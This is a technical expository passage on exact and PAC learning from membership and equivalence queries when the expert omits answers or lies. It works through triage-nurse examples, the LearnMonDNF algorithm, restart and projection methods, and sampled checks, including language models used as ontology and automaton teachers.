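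Angluin and colleagues show how to describe a large area of ignorance briefly by combining several ordinary concepts. The combination returns yes where every concept gives yes, no where every concept gives no, and unknown everywhere else. Suppose the nurse records 20 symptoms and can't decide whether a fever and a stiff neck are enough to send someone to the doctor, or whether the patient must also have a rash. She can't answer for any patient with a fever and a stiff neck but no rash, which covers 131,072 patients. That number is far too large to use as an error budget, and Delimit would have to work through all those patients on its way up to it. But two short rules, "fever and stiff neck" and "fever and stiff neck and rash", completely describe what the nurse knows.

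The change of goal also removes the difficulty caused by the adversary who withholds answers about every patient with both x1 and x2. A learner that has to find the true rule may need exponential time in this case, but one that has to map the nurse's knowledge only needs to report that she says no to everyone who doesn't have both symptoms and doesn't know about the rest. The report is less than the interviewer wanted, but it is accurate and shows which patients to ask someone else about.

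Efficient algorithms exist in this model when the expert's knowledge is the agreement of a fixed number of monotone DNF formulas, decision trees or finite automata, among other classes. But Frazier and colleagues prove that gaps in the expert's knowledge make conjunctions of Horn clauses as hard to learn as general DNF formulas. Horn clauses are implications such as "whoever has A and B also has C", and a learner with a perfect expert can identify conjunctions of them in polynomial time. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* cites an earlier result that membership queries don't help a learner with general DNF formulas if one-way functions exist.

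An expert who cannot classify a case may still know how it relates to other cases. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (2026) uses this knowledge to learn finite automata when several targets are acceptable. The teacher says "yes" if every acceptable target contains the case, "no" if none does, and "don't know" if only some do. The learner can then offer other cases as hints, and the teacher can reply with an implication such as "if this one belongs, so does that one", which must hold for every acceptable target.

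A nurse might be in this position if hospitals follow different triage rules. Asked about a patient with a fever and a rash, she can't give one answer that holds for every hospital. But she may know that any hospital that sends this patient to a doctor also sends a patient with a stiff neck and a rash. An interviewer who records only "I don't know" would lose that information, so it helps to ask after an omission which other cases would have to be decided the same way.

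## Learning when some answers are lies but hypotheses are checked reliably

Lies are harder to deal with than omissions because the learner cannot tell which answers are false. Angluin and colleagues prove that a learner of monotone DNF can recover from up to ℓ persistent lies, placed by an adversary, as long as every equivalence query is answered correctly. The lies make the interview longer, but the learner stops only when an equivalence query confirms its hypothesis, so its final rule is exactly right.

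The expert's answers are still worth having, because equivalence queries alone are not enough to learn monotone DNF in polynomial time.

### Why deleting wrong terms is not enough

When the triage nurse wrongly said yes about 1011, the learner adopted a false term that it could not remove. The obvious repair, which works for omissions, is to delete every term that covers a patient who is given as a counterexample and should stay home. In that interview, this repair would have left the right rule.

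With other lies, this repair can trap the learner in a loop. Suppose the rule is still "fever and stiff neck" and the nurse's only lie is a yes about 0100, the patient with just a stiff neck. The learner works down from 1111 to 0100 and proposes "x2". The check returns 0111, a patient with every symptom except fever, and the learner deletes the term. Its hypothesis is empty again, so the next counterexample can be 1111 again. The nurse repeats all her answers, including the lie, and the learner returns to 0100.

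According to Kriķis, a single error can make an algorithm designed for perfect answers run forever, output a wrong rule, or conclude that no rule fits the answers.

### Letting counterexamples overrule the expert

LearnMonDNF, the algorithm of Angluin and colleagues, avoids the loop by recording every counterexample with its correct label and checking this record before it asks the expert anything. Because the target is monotone, one entry can settle many cases. If 0111 should stay home, so should every patient with no symptoms beyond those three, so the entry settles eight cases, including 0111 itself. Likewise, if a patient should see the doctor, so should anyone with the same symptoms and more.

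The algorithm works as follows:

1. Propose the current hypothesis, which at the start covers nobody. If the check accepts it, stop.
2. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the record, with the opposite label to the one the hypothesis gave it.
3. If the hypothesis missed a patient who should see the doctor, work down from that patient. Go through the patients with one symptom fewer, move to the first who gets a yes from the record or the expert, and repeat until nobody does. Add the last patient's symptoms to the hypothesis as a term.
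4. If the hypothesis covered a patient who should stay home, delete every term that covers that patient.
5. Go back to step 1.

With the lie about 0100, the interview now ends after four equivalence queries:

| Hypothesis | Reply from the check | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1111 should see the doctor | goes down through 1101 and 1100 to 0100, where the nurse lies, and adds "x2" |
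| "x2" | 0111 should stay home | deletes "x2" |
| nobody | 1111 should see the doctor | goes down to 1100 and stops there, because the record now rules out 0100; adds "x1 and x2" |
| "x1 and x2" | yes | stops |

The learner asks about eight patients on the first descent. On the second, the record determines the answers for 0111, 0101 and 0100, and the learner can reuse the nurse's earlier answers for all the others except 1000. It asks about that one, so the interview takes nine different membership queries in total.

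The learner would have recovered just as well if the check had returned 0100, 0101 or 0110 instead of 0111. "x2" is wrong about only these four patients, and all of them have a stiff neck, so a no for any of them implies a no for 0100. The same reasoning applies whenever the hypothesis covers someone who should stay home. Some term covers that patient, and the learner added it only because the patient with exactly the term's symptoms got a yes. That yes must have been a lie, and from then on the learner follows the record instead.

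The original algorithm would have avoided the lie about 0100. It tests each symptom only once, so after the no for 0111 it would never have asked about anyone without a fever. LearnMonDNF retests symptoms because a no might be a lie. If the nurse had wrongly said no about 1101, the original algorithm would have kept the cough permanently, but LearnMonDNF would have tested it again after dropping the rash and still reached 1100.

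Once the check accepts a hypothesis, the interviewer can also compare the nurse's answers with that rule. Every mismatch is a lie, so the comparison gives a complete list of the mistakes she made on the questions the algorithm needed.

### What a lie can cost

In the first triage interview, a wrong yes did more damage than a wrong no because the learner could not delete a term. With LearnMonDNF, a wrong no does more damage. It can add many counterexamples, while a wrong yes adds at most two, one that leads the learner to the false term and one that removes it.

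Suppose the nurse lies only once, by answering no about 1100, the patient who has just the fever and the stiff neck. From 1111, the learner gets down to 1101 and adds "x1 and x2 and x4". The next counterexample can be 1110, which gives "x1 and x2 and x3". The check must then return 1100, which gives "x1 and x2" and makes the other two terms redundant. With 20 symptoms, 18 patients have the fever, the stiff neck and exactly one other symptom, and the check could return all of them before it returns the patient with just the fever and the stiff neck.

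The general bound comes from counting the patients at which the learner can stop removing symptoms. It stops at a patient who gets a yes if removing any one symptom gives a patient who gets a no. If all answers are correct, there are m stopping points, one for each term of the target. A wrong yes adds at most one, the patient it is about, and a wrong no adds at most n, because the learner may now stop at any patient with one more symptom than the patient it is about.

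The learner never stops at the same patient twice. If the term from the first visit is still in the hypothesis, it already covers the new counterexample, which then isn't one. If the learner has deleted the term, the record now gives a no for that patient. So with a wrong yeses and b wrong noes, at most m + a + nb counterexamples can lead the learner to a new term. At most a further ones can make it delete terms, since each of those exposes a wrong yes. Whatever the mix of lies, the total is at most

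m + ℓ(n + 1).

A descent takes at most n questions at the first step, n − 1 at the second and so on, or n(n + 1)/2 altogether. At most m + nℓ counterexamples start a descent, so the learner needs at most

(m + nℓ) · n(n + 1)/2

membership queries, which is on the order of mn² + ℓn³.

For 20 symptoms, five terms and three lies, these formulas give at most 68 counterexamples and 65 × 210 = 13,650 membership queries, compared with 160 membership queries for three omissions. Angluin and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could handle lies with closer to the number of queries needed for omissions. For monotone DNF, they had no lower bound beyond the trivial one that the learner must ask more questions than the expert answers wrongly.

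The number of counterexamples the learner needs also depends on which ones the check returns. Take the earlier interview about 20 symptoms, in which the nurse believed that nobody with fewer than four needs a doctor. In the worst case, the check first returns the 153 patients who have the fever, the stiff neck and two other symptoms, then the 18 with one other symptom, and finally the patient with no others. The learner then needs 172 counterexamples, whereas a truthful nurse could have taught the rule with one. But if the first counterexample is the patient with only the fever and the stiff neck, the learner finds the rule immediately, despite the nurse's false belief. It therefore helps to ask whoever checks the hypothesis for the patient with the fewest symptoms among those it wrongly sends home.

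### When the expert is wrong about 1% of cases

The guarantee is useful for an expert with a few false beliefs, but it becomes uninformative even at low error rates. A learner that remembers its answers asks about each possible patient at most once, so a bound larger than the number of possible patients adds no information. With 20 symptoms and a five-term rule, the bound on membership queries passes that number at only 250 lies, an error rate of 0.024%. At an error rate of 1%, or about 10,485 lies, the bound is 44 million, which is 42 times the number of possible patients.

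The bound on counterexamples is still below the number of patients at this point, but at 1% it is no help either, since it allows about 220,000 counterexamples. If the learner may propose any list of patients as its hypothesis, it could do better by asking about every patient once, proposing the list of everyone who got a yes, and correcting one lie with each counterexample. That takes at most 10,486 equivalence queries.

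Counting only the lies that come up during the interview does not help either. In the worst case, each additional lie can add another 4,200 questions. If 1% of the answers are wrong, those questions produce 42 more lies, each of which can add another 4,200 questions, so no finite number of questions is guaranteed to be enough. An actual interview may well go better than the worst case, but only because of luck or some property of the errors that the theorem does not use.

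### Lies that look like exceptions

LearnMonDNF depends on monotonicity, which lets one counterexample override answers about other cases. For other concept classes, Angluin and colleagues treat an expert's lies as exceptions to the rule. The nurse who wrongly says yes about 0100 answers as she would if the rule were "fever and stiff neck, or a stiff neck and nothing else".

A class is *closed under finite exceptions* if changing a rule's labels on finitely many cases always gives another rule in the class. For efficient learning, the length of the changed rule's description must also grow at most polynomially with the lengths of the original rule and the list of exceptions.

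Decision trees have this property. A tree for the triage rule first tests for a fever and, if there is one, for a stiff neck. Patient 0100 has no fever, so the path ends at a "no" after one test. To add the exception for this patient, we replace that "no" with three more tests, for the stiff neck, the cough and the rash, and put a "yes" at the end of the path that only 0100 takes. The other new branches end in "no". The tree now has five tests instead of two. In general, each exception adds at most n tests.

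Finite automata are also closed under finite exceptions. An automaton that accepts every string with an even number of a's needs two states. One that accepts the same strings except "aba" needs six, because it has to track whether the string so far is the beginning of "aba". A longer exception needs more states, so for automata Angluin and colleagues measure the lies by their number plus the total length of the strings. By this measure, one lie about a string of a thousand letters counts for more than several lies about short strings.

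Monotone DNF is not closed in this way. In the nurse's apparent rule, 0100 gets a yes and 0110 gets a no, so adding a cough turns a yes into a no. An ordinary algorithm for monotone DNF may then be searching for a monotone rule that doesn't exist.

An answer that looks like a lie may describe a real exception. A hospital may send everyone with a fever and a stiff neck to the doctor except patients with one particular combination of symptoms, who go straight to another ward. To an interviewer who expects a monotone rule, the nurse's answer about that combination looks like a lie. Only checking the hypothesis can show whether the nurse made a mistake or the exception is part of the target.

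Angluin and colleagues give a separate algorithm for monotone rules with up to k real exceptions and an expert who answers correctly. It proposes a rule together with a list of exceptions, which are the counterexamples the rule gets wrong. It deletes a term once more than k negative counterexamples contradict it, because a correct term cannot have that many exceptions. In the algorithm for lies, one negative counterexample is enough to delete a term. For 20 symptoms, five terms and three exceptions, the bound is 28,496 equivalence queries, compared with 69 for three lies (the 68 counterexamples and the final yes).

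### Starting again after each lie

If a class is closed under finite exceptions, any efficient algorithm that learns it from correct answers can also cope with lies. The method resembles the restarts that turn a nonstrict learner into a strict one:

1. Run the ordinary algorithm, and write down every counterexample and every answer from the expert.
2. Before each membership query, look for the case among the counterexamples. If it is there, use that label instead of asking.
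3. Whenever a new counterexample contradicts one of the expert's answers, keep the counterexamples, throw away the rest of the algorithm's work and start from the beginning.

To see why this works, consider one run between two restarts. No counterexample has contradicted the expert yet, so everything the algorithm has seen fits an altered version of the target, with one exception for each lie. This altered rule is also in the class, so the algorithm must finish about as quickly as it would if that rule were the real target. It may find the true target on the way. If it settles on the altered rule instead, the check rejects it, and any counterexample must be a case the expert lied about.

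Each restart exposes a lie that can't mislead the learner again, so the learner restarts at most ℓ times. For a decision tree with 30 tests over 20 symptoms, three lies could make the apparent tree grow to 90 tests. If the original algorithm's work grew with the square of the tree's size, each run could take nine times as long as a run with a perfect expert. The first run and three restarts together would then take 36 times as long.

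The expert need not sit through the same questions four times, because the interviewer can reuse the recorded answers.

The theorem applies directly to the finite automata of Angluin's 1987 paper. It also covers decision trees, although the known algorithm for these may propose hypotheses that are not trees. Angluin and colleagues apply it to monotone DNF by adding a table of exceptions to each formula, which makes the class closed. The resulting algorithm is far less efficient than LearnMonDNF, but it can handle both real exceptions and lies in the same interview.

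### A class where lies are much worse than omissions

For monotone rules, a lie requires more extra queries than an omission, but both numbers are manageable. Angluin and colleagues also construct a class in which the difference is far larger. Suppose an auditor knows that exactly five of a company's 40 accounts are fraudulent. An archive holds one file for every possible set of five accounts, 658,008 files in all. The target consists of the five fraudulent accounts and the file for that set. The auditor can ask an accountant about any account or file.

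If the accountant answers truthfully but leaves up to five questions unanswered, the auditor asks about all 40 accounts, then uses equivalence queries to try each possible combination of missing answers. There are at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the investigation takes at most 72 queries.

If the accountant may lie five times, however, he can call all 40 accounts clean. Five of these answers are lies, but the auditor already knew that five accounts were fraudulent, so she learns nothing. Asking about a file rules out only one set of accounts, and so does proposing a set, because the counterexample can be the file in the proposal. The class includes the files because without them every counterexample would reveal the truth about an account. In the worst case the auditor needs 658,007 queries.

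When ten of 1,024 accounts are fraudulent, a learner needs at most 2,048 queries if the expert omits answers, but more than 10²³ if the expert lies. For this class, no polynomial in the number of queries needed with omissions bounds the number needed with lies.

But the method for omissions is not strictly efficient either, because the number of guesses doubles with each additional gap. The example therefore did not settle whether efficient learning despite omissions always implies efficient learning despite lies, a question Angluin and colleagues left open in 1997.

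### Splitting the cases into blocks

Seven years later, Bisht, Bshouty and Khoury (2004) proved in *Learning with Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that there is no such gap for a large family of classes. If a learner can identify one of these classes in polynomial time from equivalence queries and correctly answered membership queries, it can also do so when some membership answers are omissions or lies. The theorem applies to classes that are *closed under projection*, which means that fixing the values of some variables in a rule always gives a rule that is still in the class. For example, if the interviewer considers only patients with a cough, the rule "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)" becomes "(x1 and x2) or x4", which is still a monotone DNF formula.

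This kind of closure is useful, at least if the learner may propose hypotheses that combine several members of the class. Suppose the ordinary algorithm needs at most q queries when the answers are correct. The learner runs it with the unreliable expert. If the algorithm exceeds q queries, or the check rejects its final hypothesis, at least one of the expert's answers was a lie. The learner cannot tell which, so it sets aside every case seen so far and divides the rest into blocks, each defined by fixing some of the variables.

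If the learner has set aside only 0100, for instance, the other fifteen patients fall into four blocks:

- the eight with a fever;
- the four with neither a fever nor a stiff neck;
- the two with a stiff neck and a cough but no fever;
- the one with a stiff neck and a rash but neither a fever nor a cough.

Within each block, the target again belongs to the class, so the learner can start a fresh copy of the algorithm there. The learner handles the set-aside cases individually, correcting each when the check returns it as a counterexample. Each copy that fails removes at least one lie from the blocks, so at most ℓ copies can fail. Each failure creates at most qn new blocks, and the total work stays polynomial.

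Unlike the restart method, this approach does not require the rule with its apparent exceptions to belong to the class. This matters for read-once formulas, which in 1997 had a known learning algorithm for perfect answers but none for adversarial omissions or lies. The theorem covers them because fixing a variable in a read-once formula leaves another read-once formula.

Bisht and colleagues state that their result closes the open problems from 1997. Classes closed under projection can still be learned in polynomial time despite omissions or lies. The theorem cannot apply to the archive whose keeper has forgotten the room number, because the work needed to learn there grows exponentially with the number of omissions.

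### When the check makes mistakes too

LearnMonDNF assumes that every counterexample is correct, so a single false one can keep it from ever finishing. Suppose the check first replies, falsely, that 0000, the patient with no symptoms, should see the doctor. Every patient has at least the symptoms of 0000, so the learner infers that every patient should see the doctor and stops asking the nurse. Each descent then ends at 0000 and produces a term that sends everyone to the doctor. The next correct counterexample removes this term, the one after that restores it, and the learner repeats this cycle forever, even if all later replies are correct and the nurse never lies.

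The algorithm of Bisht and colleagues can also handle errors in equivalence queries. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) describes their *malicious equivalence query* as one that may return a wrong counterexample, meaning a case that the hypothesis classifies correctly, for at most ℓ different cases. The check must therefore be nearly perfect, with a fixed limit on its errors, as there is on the expert's.

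This definition concerns false counterexamples, but a tired human checker seems more likely to approve a rule that is still wrong. A careful learner can detect the contradictions that a false counterexample causes, whereas a false approval ends the interview and leaves the learner no reason to ask more questions.

Similar guarantees hold when the interviewer records many features and only a few of them matter. The number of queries an *attribute-efficient* learner needs depends mainly on the number of relevant features and grows only slowly with the number of others. Any class that can be learned attribute-efficiently from perfect answers can still be learned that way when the answers to both kinds of query are corrupt, though combining the older methods either fails or wastes queries. Attribute-efficient learning could save many queries, because LearnMonDNF's bound for 1,000 features, five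 terms and three lies is about 1.5 billion membership queries, even if the rule mentions only ten features.

Some practical systems have no equivalence queries. In *constraint acquisition*, a program helps someone formulate a problem, such as an exam timetable, by showing them partial solutions and asking whether each one is acceptable. According to *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition*, researchers in this field consider equivalence queries too hard for users, and as of 2021 all the algorithms assumed correct answers and nobody had studied what happens when users make mistakes. In one of the paper's tests, learning a timetable with 276 constraints took 1,237 questions. A user who is wrong once in a hundred answers would make about twelve mistakes, and without an equivalence query to check the learned constraints, no counterexample would reveal them.

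## Replacing the reliable check when nobody can supply it

Constraint acquisition does without equivalence queries, which is not unusual. LearnMonDNF and similar algorithms need someone who can read a whole hypothesis and find a case it gets wrong, and few people can do that. In every real application of equivalence queries that Alanazi and colleagues know of, a program answers them, not a person.

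Some counterexamples are hard to supply because they describe things that don't exist. Suppose a zoologist is checking a set of rules about animals that fails to exclude feathered animals without a backbone. To give one as a counterexample, she has to think of a combination she has never seen. Obiedkov, Sertkaya and Zolotukhin, in *Probably Approximately Correct Completion of Description Logic Knowledge Bases*, give this as the reason an interviewer is very unlikely to find a suitable expert.

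### What a single lie can hide

Without a check, one persistent lie can make exact identification impossible. Suppose the interviewer records 20 symptoms. One possible rule sends a patient to the doctor only if the patient has all 20, and another never sends anyone. The rules differ only on the patient with every symptom. If the nurse may be lying about that patient, her answer can't settle which rule is right, and her answers about other patients don't help.

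No number of membership queries can distinguish two possible targets, f and g, that differ on at most 2ℓ cases if the expert may lie about ℓ cases. The cases on which they differ can be split into two groups, A and B, with at most ℓ cases in each. If the target is f, the expert can lie about everything in A. If the target is g, the expert can lie about everything in B. Either way, the expert gives g's answers on A and f's answers on B. Since f and g agree everywhere else, the learner gets the same answers whichever target is true. For omissions the limit is ℓ instead of 2ℓ, because the expert has to leave every distinguishing case unanswered.

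If every pair of possible targets differs on at least 2ℓ + 1 cases, a learner that asks about every case can always identify the true target, because it contradicts at most ℓ of the answers and every other target contradicts at least ℓ + 1. The Hamming code for Ulam's game works on the same principle.

Monotone rules fail this test even for ℓ = 1. For example, the rules "fever and stiff neck" and "fever, stiff neck and at least one further symptom" are both monotone, and they differ only on the patient who has a fever, a stiff neck and no other symptoms. A single lie about that patient therefore hides the difference.

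With 20 symptoms, however, the altered rule needs 18 terms. If the interviewer knows that the true rule is a single term with at most five symptoms, any two candidates differ on at least 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patients. Answers about all possible patients would therefore identify the rule despite up to 16,383 lies. A narrower concept class can partly replace the check if the interviewer has good reason to believe that the true rule belongs to it. Nobody will answer a million questions, though, so the learner also needs a way to use this redundancy with far fewer.

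### Asking similar questions and taking the majority

Alanazi and colleagues do this for their preference learner. Their impossibility result for unanswered questions is an instance of the argument about indistinguishable targets. They then ask what the learner can do if the bad answers are more spread out.

Suppose the learner wants to know whether someone prefers white or red wine with a certain meal. It asks the same question about meals that each differ from the original in one other feature, such as the dessert or the time of day, and takes the majority answer. If there are n features and the preference for each depends on at most k other features, at least n − 1 − k of the n − 1 similar questions have the same correct answer as the original.

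With n = 10 features and k = 2, each question has nine similar questions, and at least seven of them share its correct answer. Alanazi and colleagues prove that the learner succeeds if, for every question, at most ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ − k − 1 of the answers to its similar questions are lies, which allows one lie among the nine answers in this example. If the person omits answers but never lies, up to n − 2 − 2k may be missing, which is four of the nine here.

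This condition limits how closely the lies cluster. If they are spread evenly enough, the learner can tolerate more than 300 lies among the 5,120 possible questions, even though 128 omissions in the worst places make exact learning impossible. The method asks up to n − 1 times as many questions. The learner also can't detect when the condition fails, because someone who misunderstands every question about fish will answer all the similar questions in the same wrong way.

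### Continuing until no rival is left

A learner can also replace the check by eliminating every alternative to its hypothesis. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* describes this method for problems such as timetables. The learner starts with a list of all the constraints that might apply. It shows the user an example that satisfies every constraint it has learned so far but violates at least one still on the list. If the user accepts the example, the learner deletes all the constraints it violates. If the user rejects it, the learner asks about parts of the example until it finds a constraint responsible for the rejection. It can stop when all the remaining possibilities allow the same solutions.

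When the answers are correct, this makes equivalence queries unnecessary, but finding the next useful question is NP-complete. One earlier program, QuAcq, could take more than 30 minutes to produce one question near the end of learning the rules of Sudoku. If the program stops before it has eliminated every rival, it may return the wrong constraints.

A wrong answer is more serious, because one mistaken yes permanently deletes a true constraint. The program may then settle on a wrong set of constraints, or it may find that no set fits all the answers. The second outcome is better because it reveals a problem. However, the cause could also be that the true constraint was never on the list.

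### Checking a random sample

The usual substitute for an equivalence query is a random sample, which Angluin proposed in 1988. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) recommends this substitute because most practical systems can answer membership queries but almost none can answer equivalence queries. The interviewer draws cases at random, has each one labelled and compares the labels with the hypothesis. Any mismatch serves as a counterexample, and if there are none, the interviewer accepts the hypothesis.

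A hypothesis that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of the cases agrees with m random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If the learner chooses from |H| possible hypotheses, the probability that any of the bad ones survives is at most |H| times as large. To keep it below δ, the interviewer needs

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

For rules that consist of a single term over 20 symptoms, |H| is 2²⁰, since each symptom is either in the term or not. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln(|H|/δ) is about 18.47, and dividing by ε shows that 370 cases are enough. The bound covers all of the roughly one million rules, so the interviewer can have the 370 cases labelled once and reuse them for every hypothesis.

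The guarantee is now approximate. A uniform sample of 370 will almost certainly miss the one patient who separates "all 20 variables true" from "never true", and the PAC standard does not require the learner to distinguish those rules. As with any PAC guarantee, the sample should come from the kind of cases the finished rule will be used on.

### If the same expert labels the sample

The proof assumes the labels are correct. If the nurse who answered the membership queries also labels the sample, the guarantee is for agreement with her answers, not with the truth.

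If the nurse believes that the rule is "fever and cough", all 370 labels will fit that rule and the interviewer will accept it. In general, if the expert is wrong about a fraction η of the cases and the rule disagrees with the expert on at most a fraction ε, the rule can be wrong about up to ε + η of the cases. If an audit has put η below 1%, a sample with ε = 5% would support a claim that the rule is wrong about at most 6% of cases.

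Still, a sample labelled by the same expert can catch some mistakes. The nurse's false belief about patients with fewer than four symptoms affected very few cases, but the algorithm asked about some of them and learned a rule that was wrong about 19% of patients. In a random sample, nearly all her labels would be correct, and one would contradict the bad rule after about five cases on average. This check works when the expert is reliable on typical cases and the algorithm has asked about atypical ones.

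Occasional wrong labels can make even the right rule fail a test that allows no mismatches. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, all 370 are correct only 2.4% of the time. An algorithm that treats every counterexample as correct, as LearnMonDNF does, may never finish. The interviewer therefore has to allow some mismatches. With 1,000 labelled cases, for example, the right rule would produce about 10 mismatches on average, and a rule that is wrong about 5% of patients would produce at least 40. An interviewer who accepts a given rule only if it has at most 25 mismatches would make the wrong decision less than 1% of the time.

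Larger samples cannot remove the effect of malicious errors. Kearns and Li's limit on the malicious error rate is ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the learner's target error, so no learner can guarantee an error below about 11% if an adversary controls 10% of the examples. The two rival rules in their proof have the same role as f and g.

### Asking for exceptions to one rule at a time

People may find it easier to check a hypothesis if the interviewer breaks it into separate rules. *Attribute exploration*, a method from formal concept analysis (the mathematical study of concept hierarchies), does this. The program asks questions like "do all animals with feathers lay eggs?", and the zoologist either confirms the implication or names an animal that breaks it. The zoologist never has to describe an animal that doesn't exist.

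The program skips any implication that follows from the confirmed ones or that a known example refutes. When no questions are left, it has the shortest possible list of implications from which all the others follow. If the answers are correct, the program needs no equivalence query. But the number of questions can grow exponentially with the length of that list.

*Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov, 2019) adapts an algorithm that learns implications from membership and equivalence queries. The PAC version replaces both kinds of query with questions about implications, and needs only polynomially many of them.

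For a membership query, the learner needs to know whether a combination of attributes, say feathers and eggs, is compatible with every valid implication. It asks about each missing attribute, for instance whether all animals with feathers and eggs also have a backbone. A yes means that the combination violates a valid implication. With 20 attributes, this takes at most 20 questions.

For an equivalence query, the learner tests random combinations of attributes. The i-th check uses

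(i + ln(1/δ)) / ε

combinations, rounded up. Each check may fail with only half the probability allowed for the previous one, starting at δ/2, so the probabilities add up to less than δ however many checks there are. With ε = δ = 0.1, the first check uses 34 combinations and the tenth uses 124. At up to 20 questions each, the tenth check alone could take 2,480 questions. That is polynomial, but it is a lot to ask of a zoologist.

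Drawing the combinations uniformly is also a problem, because most of them never occur. Suppose 1,000 of the million combinations of 20 attributes are compatible with the valid implications. A useless hypothesis that rules out every combination is then wrong about only 0.1% of them. Borchmann and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, which counts the combinations for which the hypothesis yields a wrong or incomplete conclusion. In one of their examples, the hypothesis misclassifies two of sixteen combinations but yields the wrong conclusion for five.

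The choice of ε made a large difference in their experiments, which used a table of 101 animals in place of an expert. The full list for this table has 141 implications. Three runs of the basic version with ε = δ = 0.1 drew complete conclusions from about 9%, 24% and 0% of random combinations of attributes. With ε = 0.01, the figures rose to between 88% and 91%, with only 23 to 26 implications learned. By their measure, the conclusions were also correct practically every time, even though up to 29% of the learned implications were false. However, this measure is lenient, because any conclusion about a combination that no animal has counts as correct.

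An interviewer can also limit the check to cases close to a given one. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) studies *local equivalence queries*, which test whether the hypothesis is right about every case within a certain distance of a given example. With 20 symptoms and a distance of two, such a query covers 211 patients instead of about a million. Gourdeau seeks a rule that stays correct even if an adversary changes a few features of each case. For many concept classes, no learner can guarantee this under every distribution if the adversary can move a case farther than the query reaches.

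### Drawing the questions from real data

One remedy for the weakness of uniform sampling is to choose questions that will matter to whoever uses the result. Obiedkov and Sertkaya do this in *PAC Learning of Concept Inclusions for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering*, with an expert who only has to say yes or no. Their program completes an ontology so that searches of a database find more of the right answers. For instance, if the database lists someone as a surgeon, a search for doctors will miss that person unless the ontology states that every surgeon is a doctor.

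The program picks an individual from the database at random, then randomly selects some of the categories that individual is known to belong to. It asks the expert whether everything in those categories also belongs to another category. When the expert confirms a statement, the program updates its record of the individuals, which can lead to new questions.

In a test with 58 categories and 112,320 individuals, searches without learned statements found 10% of the correct answers. With ε = 0.01, the program learned about 25 statements on average, and the searches found 99%. In a version that adds only statements the expert has confirmed, choosing questions by sampling from the data raised the share to 98%, but uniform sampling raised it to only 69%.

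However, the expert in these tests was a program that answered from the complete ontology without mistakes. The 2019 method of Obiedkov and colleagues also assumes an expert with perfect knowledge, though it reduces the expert's work by first looking for each answer in the existing ontology. These results show that sampling can replace the check with little loss of accuracy, but they don't measure the damage from wrong answers.

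### Language models in the expert's place

Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues, in *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, tested a similar approach in 2025 with teachers that do make mistakes. They had language models answer questions such as "Can algae be considered a subcategory of plant?" and tried to reconstruct existing ontologies from the replies. They distinguish three kinds of error:

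- The model accepts a false statement.
- The model rejects a true one.
- The model accepts several statements but rejects another that follows from them.

The program can detect only the third kind without knowing the truth. It handles such contradictions by *closing* the answers under logical consequence, so it accepts any statement that follows from those it has already accepted. It also reuses the model's first answer to each question.

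Closure makes the answers consistent by changing a "no" to a "yes", but the "no" may have been right. One of the learned ontologies contained the false statement that every carnivore is a mammal. Once a program has accepted that statement, closure extends everything the program has accepted about mammals to all carnivores, even where the model would correctly answer "no".

To replace equivalence queries, the program generated random statements and had the same model label them. Magnini and colleagues calculated the number of statements with the formula ln(|H|/δ)/ε, setting ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. The number ranged from 139 for a small university ontology to 1,119 for one about cells.

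They measured the results by the F1 score, which combines the share of learned statements that are correct (precision) with the share of correct statements that the program learned (recall). A score of 1 is perfect.

| Ontology | Average F1 with language models | F1 with a teacher that never errs |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Cell | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Football | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Generations (family relations) | 0.48 | 0.92 |
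| University | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The right-hand column shows that the sampled check caused a fairly small loss, even with a generous ε. Most of the loss came from the models' answers, mainly from false acceptances, since average precision was lower than recall on every ontology. In four of the sixteen runs on the cell ontology, the program ended up accepting every possible statement, although only 16% were true. With simple instructions, average F1 was also higher for questions in plain English (0.51) than for questions in a formal notation (0.26).

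The four models were small open ones from 2023 and 2024, so current models would probably score much higher. But even with a better model, the program stops when its ontology matches the model's answers, so an error that the model makes consistently will pass the check.

### Letting the world supply the counterexamples

Research on learning automata from language models has mostly kept answering membership queries separate from supplying counterexamples. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024), in *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, described a teacher whose membership answers may contain random persistent errors. Chen and colleagues later designed a statistical test for such a teacher, but it still needs valid counterexamples from another source. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* proves that a learner cannot identify every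 automaton exactly in polynomial time from membership queries alone, even if the answers are error-free and the teacher also reveals which next symbols can still lead to an accepted string.

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) uses the video game Minecraft as a source of counterexamples. A user gives an instruction such as "collect diamonds, but sleep at night". A language model, GPT-5.5, judges whether sequences of events fit the instruction, and the learner builds automata from its answers. An agent in the game then acts on these automata. If an automaton predicts success but the agent doesn't reach its goal, the sequence of events becomes a counterexample, regardless of the language model's judgment.

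The agent found a diamond and slept at night in all five trials. Two agents that write their own programs, each tested with and without extra checks during the run, did not do both in any of twenty trials. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are small.

The method combines the automaton for the task with the one for the constraint, and guarantees that the result allows exactly the behaviour that both allow. This does not prove that either automaton captures the user's instruction. The game can show whether the agent has a diamond, but not what the user meant by "night". If the learner leaves out an event that matters and the game still reports success, nothing prompts the learner to check for the omission. A person can supply counterexamples for constraints whose meaning is unclear, though nobody did so in this comparison.

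### Counterexamples from people who use the rule

The interviewer can put a hypothesis into use and wait for complaints instead of asking someone to inspect it. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) bases a new version of the model on this idea. A company releases a system, users report a mistake, and the company releases a corrected version. Each release acts as an equivalence query. Alanazi and colleagues had earlier considered this interpretation but saw no sensible use for it in learning preferences, because a shop needs to find the best product for a customer and has no reason to predict the customer's choice between any two products.

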